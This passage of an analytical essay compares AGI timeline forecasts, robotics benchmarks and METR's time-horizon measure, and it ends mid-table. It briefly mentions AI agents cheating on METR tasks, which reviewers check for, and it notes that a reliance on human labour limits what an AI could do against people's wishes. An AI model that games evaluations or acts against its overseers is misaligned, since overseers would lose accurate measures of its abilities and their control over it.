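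One version, answered by 1,714 people, was about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, answered by 774, was about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates that Sarma and colleagues quote, 2047 and 2116, are the years when the average curves for the two versions reached a 50% probability.

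The gap between tasks and occupations was more than sixty years in all three surveys:

| Survey | All tasks, 50% | All occupations, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap also appears in the raw answers from 2023, so the curve fitting didn't create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that among people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations.

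Both versions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so deployment, the explanation Sarma and colleagues offered, can account for the gap only if many respondents ignored that instruction. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out that only the tasks version told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the occupations version came after questions about specific jobs. One of those questions asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. That may have focused them on the hardest occupation to automate, which determines when all occupations are automatable.

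Another change in wording had a large effect, even though the event stayed the same. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. For all tasks, the first group's forecasts reached 50% in 17 years and the second group's in 34.

Adamczewski recommends combining the tasks and occupations answers with equal weight, which gives a median of 2073. Adamczewski argues that people will quote a single number anyway, and that they now usually choose the earlier one. Of seven articles that cited either result, six gave only the date for tasks. But 2073 isn't a date that respondents gave for either event, and a planner learns more from seeing how far apart the two answers are. Adamczewski also mentions a more skeptical reading, that expert opinion about the date is "undefined or unstable".

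These surveys are outdated as forecasts, since most of the answers predate the last three years of AI progress. They are still good evidence about the effects of wording, because that progress doesn't undermine the random assignment.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put several AGI questions to the same 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters. They discussed their forecasts in teams for four months. One question defined "advanced AI" as a system that could pass the Turing test, the question-and-answer dataset and APPS from Barnett's question, with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. The superforecasters' median date was 2060. Another question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. A straight line between those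 figures crosses 50% in about 2077, roughly 17 years after their median date for the first question.

In a follow-up survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070. This survey defined AGI differently, as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The same straight line gives about a 42% chance of Bostrom's affirmation by that year. The survey offered no rewards for accuracy, which may have made people less careful. It also overlapped with the release of ChatGPT, but that should have raised the probabilities. Hadshar concludes that the forecasters saw AGI as much further away than "advanced AI". On that reading, they saw passing the list of tests and replacing human workers as very different events.

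### Do forecasters answer the headline or the fine print?

People who quote the Metaculus questions sometimes describe them as forecasts of machines that outperform humans at everything, but the criteria don't require that. People disagree about whether the forecasters make the same mistake, and nobody knows how many have read the criteria.

The two questions' recent history suggests that many forecasters have read the resolution criteria. The stronger question's median moved nine months earlier between October 2025 and mid-March 2026, while the weaker question's moved eight months later between October 2025 and about June 2026. Forecasters who were reacting only to the general idea of AGI should have moved both dates in the same direction. The difference is easier to explain if many of them were considering which tests remained and whether anyone would run them. The Manifold traders who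 bet on "no" because of an Atari game had clearly read the criteria.

On the other hand, Metaculus shows a list of "key factors" that users have attached to the stronger question. In early December 2026 the list included a war over Taiwan, regulation of AI companies, export controls on chips and funding for AI companies, but nothing about a model car or a Turing test. The listed factors would affect AI progress in general, so they also bear on the criteria. But if two of the four tests need someone to stage them, one would expect the list to mention it. The users who write these factors may not be typical of the 1,900 forecasters, so the omission is suggestive at most.

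Another Metaculus question asks how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was 28.1 months. Adding that to the weaker question's date of September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the date then shown for the first general AI system. Medians don't add exactly, especially when the distributions have long tails, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. Still, this order is what we would expect if some people count from when AI seems weakly general to them and others count from when a system meets the weaker question's criteria, including exploring all 24 rooms.

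The clearest sign that labels matter comes from the survey after the 2022 tournament. It defined "transformative AI" as any scenario in which world output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, and superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of this by 2070. When a separate question described the same growth without the label and set the deadline at 2100, they gave 3%, even though a later deadline can't make an event less likely. The gap was larger among experts across all fields, who gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. These respondents had no rewards at stake, so the result may overstate the effect among Metaculus users, who are scored.

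Both sides are probably right about some forecasters, and the mixture can change. As long as all the tests on a list look far away, forecasters will give similar dates whether they answer the headline or the fine print. The choice matters much more once most of the tests have been passed, because careful forecasters then concentrate on the last one and their median becomes less and less informative about AI in general.

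### Comparing 2027, 2030 and 2050

Three forecasts published or updated in 2026 seem to disagree by more than twenty years. The earliest is the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which uses a model and several extrapolations of recent trends to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This milestone is defined roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

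The latest is from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

1. It can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", in all sectors and measured against 2025 performance. It has to do so on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks" in each occupation.
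2. Its inference cost, meaning the cost of running it, is at most five times the cost of equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the same summary defines the date differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile. But the footnote sets no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation, so a system could fail completely in a few occupations and still qualify. Anyone who quotes the LEAP date should say which definition they mean.

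Panelists gave the probability that more than half of them will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then the year they expect this agreement if it happens. They didn't directly forecast the arrival of such a system.

| Forecast | Event | Date | When made | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
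| Metaculus | One system passes four tests | 29 April 2030 | Early December 2026 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050 (expert median) | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | It happens before 2100 |

The conditions make the true gap wider than it looks. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that the event happens before 2100, and 2050 is the median only for those cases. The overall probability by a given year is

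P(by year *t*) = 0.8 × P(by year *t*, given that it happens before 2100).

This gives 40% by 2050. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall probability by then is 60%, and it passes 50% around 2057. The calculation is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. But 2057 is the fairer comparison with Metaculus' 2030, which is not conditional on AGI ever arriving. The AI Futures date depends on a condition that makes it earlier, and a reader who thinks governments or companies may well slow AI down should expect a later date.

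The survey date explains at most a few years of the difference. LEAP's experts answered in April and May, before much of the year's news. Between mid-March and early December, the Metaculus median moved about two years and four months earlier. If the experts' median had moved by the same amount, it would have gone from 2050 to 2047 or 2048. New evidence has a larger proportional effect on short forecasts. Less than three months before the November update, the most bullish AI Futures author had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

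Definitions account for some of the difference. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to master one occupation, while LEAP's AGI has to master every primarily non-physical one, at a limited cost and in a product that is on sale. A company could also use a superhuman researcher internally for some time before anyone could buy it, and a panel majority might take a while to accept that AGI had arrived.

How many years this adds depends on the forecaster. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That milestone is much closer to LEAP's definition, but it moves their date by perhaps a year because they expect automated researchers to develop the remaining abilities very quickly. Someone who thinks each profession will need its own data, tools and testing could accept their date for automating AI research and still expect LEAP's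 AGI in the 2040s. Changing the definitions would not settle their disagreement about how fast progress spreads from AI research to other work.

Hadshar judges the 2022 tournament's "advanced AI" list to be harder than Metaculus' weaker question and easier than the stronger one. The tournament's superforecasters gave a date of 2060, later than the Metaculus medians of the time, which were 2028 for the weaker question and 2040 for the stronger. If definitions were the main cause of disagreement, the tournament's date should have fallen between those two. The lists aren't perfectly nested, because the tournament's includes the Atari game and the stronger Metaculus question doesn't. But the weaker question includes it too, and Metaculus users still expected that one to resolve in 2028. The choice of forecasters and the way the organizers asked them therefore seem to have made a difference of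 at least twenty years.

The tournament's experts gave 2046 for the same list, fourteen years earlier than its superforecasters. On the LEAP panel in 2026, superforecasters gave 2047 and experts gave 2050, so neither group consistently gives the later date. "Expert" is also a broad term. For an earlier round of the panel, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

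The forecasts also influence one another. Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's November post among the factors that bring the stronger question's date closer. A planner who sees both dates move earlier in the same month shouldn't count that as two independent pieces of evidence.

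## Questions about robots

LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about robotics in a separate wave. The stronger Metaculus question does include physical work, but its only physical test is whether a robot can assemble a model car. If that is the last of the four tests a system passes, it will determine the question's resolution date.

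Planners usually want to know when AI will do varied physical work reliably, cheaply and on a large scale. A labor ministry may care most about the early stages, when robots start to replace people in warehouses or hotels. A safety researcher may be more interested in a later stage, when factories, mines and power stations run without human workers. Until then, an AI system needs people to build its chips and repair its power supply, which limits what it could do against their wishes.

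### The model-car criterion, clause by clause

Metaculus requires "general robotic capabilities" of the type needed to assemble a 1:8 scale model, from around 2021, of the Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent model. The robot must work autonomously from human-readable instructions "when equipped with appropriate actuators". A single demonstration is enough.

Assembling a detailed kit is a reasonable test of part of what the question is meant to measure. The parts are small, they have to go together in the right order, and an early mistake may only show up later. But the work is done on a table and involves no heavy loads, cloth, food, stairs or people walking past, so a robot could build the kit and still be useless on a building site or in a kitchen.

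The instructions clause seems intended to test whether a robot can learn an unfamiliar job by reading about it, as a new worker would. However, the criterion doesn't stop developers from training the robot on this very kit. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains the usual method. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and the developers train a model on the results. A robot trained this way to build the Ferrari would hardly need the instructions.

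Actuators are the parts that move a robot, such as the motors in its arms and fingers. Allowing any appropriate actuators keeps the focus on the AI, so that a capable system won't fail because its robot's hands aren't good enough. It also lets a laboratory build a million-dollar robot with fingers shaped for the parts of one kit.

"Autonomously" rules out remote control during the test, but this is hard to check from a video. Cone and McLoughlin (2025) noted in *Are humanoid robots creepy?* that one high-profile prototype still required a person to operate it remotely. Whoever resolves the question would need to know whether someone off camera was controlling the robot.

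Accepting an equivalent model reduces the risk of a false no. Otherwise the question could stay open for years after robots had become good at assembly, just because nobody had tested one on this particular model car. But it also adds some ambiguity, since an administrator might have to decide whether a flat-pack wardrobe is as hard to assemble as a model Ferrari, and forecasters have to guess the ruling.

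Somebody still has to stage the demonstration, so the outcome depends partly on something other than what robots can do. That may matter less than it seems, because robotics companies respond to public challenges. In September 2025 Holson posted 15 tasks for humanoid robots, such as buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt and opening a door with a key, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months.

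Because one demonstration is enough, the criterion sets no limit on failures, time or cost, and it doesn't require a second robot or room. It therefore leaves out most of what a planner means by "reliably, cheaply and in large numbers".

### What other questions count

AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) includes three physical tasks from the group's first expert survey. The first is to assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, using "non-specialized robotics hardware". This resembles the model car task, but the robot must be able to assemble new sets, and the hardware condition rules out the custom rig. The second is to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. The third is for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers of city streets. This is the least useful task to a planner, since a robot could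 win the race without being able to pick up a cup. None of the three tasks has a required success rate.

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, use a test similar to the car test. A robot must assemble a piece of IKEA furniture comparable to a dressing table in at most four times the time an average person takes. It must not have trained on that furniture model, and the result must be sound enough for normal use. Their warehouse task, picking up and moving items of varying weight and fragility, also requires a success rate of over 99%.

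A third approach is to test robots in unfamiliar places. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) describes a test in which a robot must make coffee without any mistakes in three unfamiliar settings as complex as an ordinary home. Gunz gives 2034 as the median expert prediction but doesn't identify the experts. Three successes in a row is a weak test of reliability if a company can keep trying. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of passing a round of three, and a 74% chance of passing at least one of ten rounds.

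Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and sells for under $20,000. In July 2026 the forecast was 74%, based on 112 forecasters. But Unitree's G1 humanoid was already selling for $13,500 in March, according to Fortune (2026), so the answer depends mainly on what counts as "general-purpose" and as learning a task. Users listed "Resolution criteria uncertainties" among the factors that make a "yes" more likely, so some of them apparently expect a generous ruling.

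Other questions are about the number of robots. Mantic lists a market on whether there will be more than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2030. The accompanying article refers to robots "deployed in real-world settings", a phrase that could include a robot that greets visitors at a theme park.

Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* forecasts how employment in those jobs will change by 2027, 2030 and 2035. This is close to what a labor ministry needs, but employment also depends on interest rates, trade and how many people move house, so robots wouldn't necessarily be the cause of a fall.

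### One success in fifty tries

Suppose a company gives its robot fifty copies of the Ferrari kit. The robot builds one car properly and ruins the other 49.

| What the question counts | Example | Answer | What a planner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | Has any robot built the kit? | Yes | Current AI and hardware can do it at least occasionally |
| A success rate | Can a robot complete 90% of the kits it starts? | No | Nobody could rely on it for this work |
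| Deployment | Are 10,000 robots doing assembly like this for paying customers? | No | Industry hasn't changed yet |

The answer to the demonstration question depends partly on the company's patience. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts, 64% in fifty and 98% in two hundred. The criterion doesn't require anyone to disclose the number of attempts, so a company could publish a video of the one success and withhold the failures.

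Fifty attempts are more than enough to settle the success-rate question here. One success in fifty is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 0.05% and 11%, far below 90%. Establishing high reliability takes many more attempts. The company would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a hundred kits.

The single success is still useful as an early warning. If the kit takes 400 steps and any slip ruins it, a robot that completes 2% of its kits makes a mistake about once every 100 steps. To complete 90%, it could make a mistake only about once every 3,800 steps. So the planner learns that the robot already performs most steps correctly, but that its error rate has to fall almost fortyfold before anyone could depend on it.

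A deployment question would give the planner better evidence, but much later. It could also resolve "no" for reasons unrelated to the robot's skill. For example, a robot that built 99% of its kits but cost $2 million would pass the other two tests and still find few buyers.

### Which tests current robots pass

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found no robot close to passing the IKEA test. The closest was a Berkeley robot that held the planks of a simple shelf in place while a person drove all the screws. The final plank had special handles for the robot to grip. The model car is probably at least as hard to assemble, because it has smaller parts. The Metaculus question was still open in December.

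Robots are closer to meeting the criteria for folding laundry. Physical Intelligence's robots had folded laundry in unfamiliar homes, and Rivière and Denain judged the robots reasonably reliable. But robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, so they probably didn't meet AI Impacts' requirement to match a shop worker's speed.

Holson's challenges show that robots can demonstrate a task well before they can do it reliably. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged a success rate of only about 52% on these tasks, according to Rivière and Denain. Holson warns that they might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. Even so, the results led Holson to reduce the minimum wait for home robots from 15 years to six. Holson compares home robots to Waymo's self-driving cars, which were on the roads in 2009 but which Holson couldn't pay to ride in until 2024.

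A robot with a high success rate may still not be deployed. The company Figure showed a humanoid sorting packages in an hour of uncut video, with over 95% reliability but about four times slower than an average worker. As of February, Rivière and Denain knew of no real-world use of it.

Warehouse picking is the clearest case of robots passing a demanding test and then being deployed. Amazon's Vulcan arm stows items as different as books and bags of candy at close to human speed, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes in Gap warehouses. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such warehouses is above 99%. But both robots depend on special arrangements, since Vulcan works in an area without people and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right container. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how robots would perform in homes or on building sites, where nobody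 can rearrange everything to suit a robot.

### Why counting robots is harder than it sounds

Published figures for robot shipments in 2026 differ by almost a factor of two, even though a count of deployed robots seems like the most objective of the three measures. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 廖 (2026) reports that Zhang Feng, the head of a Chinese industry body, said China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, 97% of the world total. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives just over 22,000 for the same six months. A question about whether shipments would pass 30,000 could have resolved either way, depending on the source named in its criteria.

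The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and 38,000 for the year so far, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. That leaves about 22,000 for the first half, which matches Yu's figure, though both figures may come from the same count.

Many of these robots don't do industrial or household work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids customers installed in 2025 were doing work. Buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. Counterpoint likewise attributes most of the growth in the third quarter to theme parks, shops and public venues. Mantic's market could plausibly resolve yes in 2027 if it counts every humanoid shipped, but if it counts only those doing jobs that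 people used to do, the total was still a small fraction of 100,000.

Orders are an even poorer measure of the work robots do. Agility Robotics has the longest commercial record in humanoids, and customers had committed nine facilities to its robots. But Nexithon Technologies found only three robots at Agility's flagship customer, and revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026. A related party had ordered 1,000 robots for $300 million, due to ship in 2027.

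A question that counts only humanoids leaves out Vulcan and Stretch, but one that counts all robots includes too many. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) gives the worldwide scale, and most industrial robots follow a script or a remote operator.

Investment is another tempting proxy because the figures are easy to find. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* reviews a failed prediction that funding for humanoids would trail off. The forecasters doubted that companies would soon find profitable uses for the robots. Investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, so they scored the prediction as a miss. Their doubts about profitable uses may still prove correct.

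### From a capable robot to millions of them

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) considers a future in which robots can do most manual tasks. Developers can copy software almost instantly, but factories have to build each robot. Bank of America projects that annual humanoid shipments will reach 1.2 million by 2030, according to Fortune. That may be optimistic, since the bank also projected 90,000 for 2026, more than twice what Counterpoint had counted after three quarters.

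On the employment question, the forecaster Yann Riviere points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots. At one robot per job, it would take nearly six years of production at the projected 2030 rate. It would take longer if the robots were slow. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in five hours, so replacing an eight-hour worker would take more than one.

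Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in August 2026 that truly versatile humanoids could still be five to ten years away if development is slow (International Business Times, *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade*, 2026). The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as home electricity and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale deployment to do so. AI might shorten that by helping to design robots and the factories that make them. But if the historical pattern holds, a robot could build the Ferrari decades before industry can run without human manual labor.

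## Questions about long tasks and planning

A project that takes a person three months usually poses problems that an hour-long task does not. The client may not know what they want until they see a first attempt. The work depends on other people's approval or contributions, and a wrong early decision can go unnoticed for weeks. Employers and safety researchers want to know when AI will be able to complete such a project on its own.

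Many forecasts about long tasks and planning use a single proxy, the time horizon, which the Berkeley research nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the version in use for most of 2026:

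1. METR assembles a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. This version had 228 tasks, and the longest would take a person about 30 hours.
2. Skilled professionals do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's human time. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task.
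3. An AI model attempts each task six times, with software tools and a limit on how much it can write. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the AI's probability of success for each task length.
5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

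where *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI has even odds on four-hour tasks, and its odds halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are then 2 to 1 (67%) on two-hour tasks and 4 to 1 (80%) on one-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour.

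The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often take it to be how long the AI can work by itself. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

The percentage in a time horizon mostly reflects what share of tasks of that length an AI can do, and only partly how reliably it does each one. An 80% horizon of one hour therefore doesn't mean that the AI fails any given one-hour task a fifth of the time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks it always completed could depend on it for those, but rerunning it on the ones it always failed would achieve little.

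### Why forecasters use it

Most benchmarks are useful for a year or two, until the best models get nearly everything right. The time horizon puts models from different years on one scale, and hours are easier to understand than a test score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the measure, quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

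The trend has also been smooth enough to encourage extrapolation. METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days, and got the same figure when it moved to the 228-task suite in January 2026. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks that appear in both suites.

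A smooth past trend is also consistent with very different forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to the data. The curves fit about equally well, but their predictions differed widely.

### What the LEAP panel expected

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the date when a model would reach eight hours. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours.

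| Group | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | 80% horizon of eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That was above the public's median and close to the other two groups' medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

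The two expert medians imply very different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months, which is the long-run trend. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only about one and a quarter more doublings, yet the experts expected that to take at least three years. Starting from the Mythos result, a doubling every seven months would have reached eight hours by about February 2027.

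Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown. Others may have doubted that METR would be able to measure an eight-hour horizon, a sensible reason to give a late date but one unrelated to what AI can do. Many panelists may also never have compared their two answers. Medians on two questions needn't come from the same people, but a mismatch this large should make a planner hesitate to use 2030 as the date when AI will be able to do a day's work.

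The 80% horizon adds another problem because the fitted curve has only two parameters, so its upper and lower ends can't move separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

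The questions can also wrongly resolve to no because METR doesn't test every model. METR warns readers on its page not to treat its results as a complete record, and after the update of 8 May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon.

### What the tasks include and leave out

METR's longer tasks involve some planning. A typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A long time horizon is therefore evidence that an AI can keep track of what it has tried and recover from mistakes.

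METR's tasks leave out other parts of what the questions are meant to measure. The goals are clear, because a program has to score the result. The tasks are also self-contained, so an AI doesn't have to persuade a colleague or wait for a supplier. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

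The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who may need a day for something a longtime employee does in an hour. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents work that an experienced employee would finish in less than a day.

A model's time horizon on software tasks clearly doesn't carry over to office work in general. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 tasks that involve operating a computer, and two people estimated how long each would take. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, and its success rate fell steadily to zero on the 17 tasks over 163 minutes. Longer tasks were harder, as METR's curve would predict, but GPT-5.5 was far below 50% even on the shortest group, while the older GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of over two hours on METR's tasks. OSWorld's scoring is strict, since one missed checkpoint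 counts as a failure, and companies have released stronger models since.

In some fields, how long a task takes a person only weakly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR found this for video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found it across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, a planner can learn little about which tasks AI can do from a statement like "AI can do two-hour tasks".

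### Whether an hour means the same thing everywhere on the scale

Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. In METR's formula, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They replaced log₂ *t* with a flexible curve *f*(log₂ *t*) and fitted its shape to the data. The new curve predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than the straight line did.

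The relationship between how long tasks took people and how hard they were for AI was close to a straight line, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The best models passed this flat stretch some time ago, so it has little effect on the LEAP questions. It matters more as a warning about longer tasks, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks beyond the current range should continue the straight line. If the difficulty of software tasks levels off between one week and one month, a small improvement in AI could make horizons jump from a week to a month. If difficulty rises more steeply instead, the trend could appear to stall while AI kept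 improving.

The paper lists five questions about whether a time horizon is valid and tests only the last two: whether the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty, and whether equal steps mean the same thing. It assumes good answers to the other three, including whether the tasks represent real work. The flaw it found is therefore separate from the problem of unclear goals and dealing with other people.

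METR's human times are another source of error. They are missing or unusable for 29% of the tasks, and METR treats the rest as exact even though they come from about four attempts each. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable:

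- Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28–47%.
- A systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every human time were too low by the same factor, every horizon would be too low by that factor as well, but the number of months between doublings would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, in which case the longest human times would be too low and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

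METR's trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, but most questions set a threshold in hours. An error by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the long-run pace. For the Mythos result, an error that large gives a range of about 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The best model in May could therefore have been still below April's 1.5 hours, or close to the eight hours that experts expected in 2030.

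### METR's update of November 2026

By May the suite's tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

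On tasks with checkable answers, the length of task that AI models can finish has been growing faster. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months.

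The work-week figure appears to be a 50% horizon, so its implications for LEAP's questions are unclear. In March and April, the best 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, an eightfold gap. If the same gap applies to a 40-hour week, the 80% horizon is now about five hours. That would be well above all three groups' medians for 2026 but below the eight-hour mark, if results from a revised suite count toward the question.

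Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, describes two such tasks. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

According to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal, however, writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. These statements are hard to reconcile unless METR's bar is lower than being useful to its staff. Still, both are consistent with models having improved a lot in a year without yet producing an evaluation that METR would want to use.

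OpenAI has found a similar gap in its own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, a figure from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). On METR's curve, an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed much more often on three-hour tasks, about 93% of the time if the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, or 85% on a flatter curve where the 50% horizon is eight times the 80% horizon.

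The comparison is rough, because the figures may come from different models and the two organizations may time tasks differently. Part of the gap may also arise because OpenAI's researchers already know the project, so a task that takes one of them three hours could take METR's outside contractors several days. Even so, the gap matters to employers, because they want the AI to do work that depends on knowing the project.

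### What horizon would mean that AI can automate coding?

A forecaster who uses the trend to predict automated coding, such as the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, has to decide how long a horizon is enough, and nobody knows. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to automated coding, and one of its authors cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one.

Both doubts are reasonable. An AI as dependable as the best engineers on projects of every length would have no finite 80% horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 80%. But a horizon of a few weeks might be enough if a person or another AI could divide the work well, since companies already divide large programs into pieces that take one person a week or two. An AI could also have a horizon of a year on self-contained tasks and still do poor work on a code base full of unwritten rules.

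The dates below extrapolate linearly from the Mythos result, counting a year as 2,000 working hours. They show how much the requirement matters, but I wouldn't use them as forecasts.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
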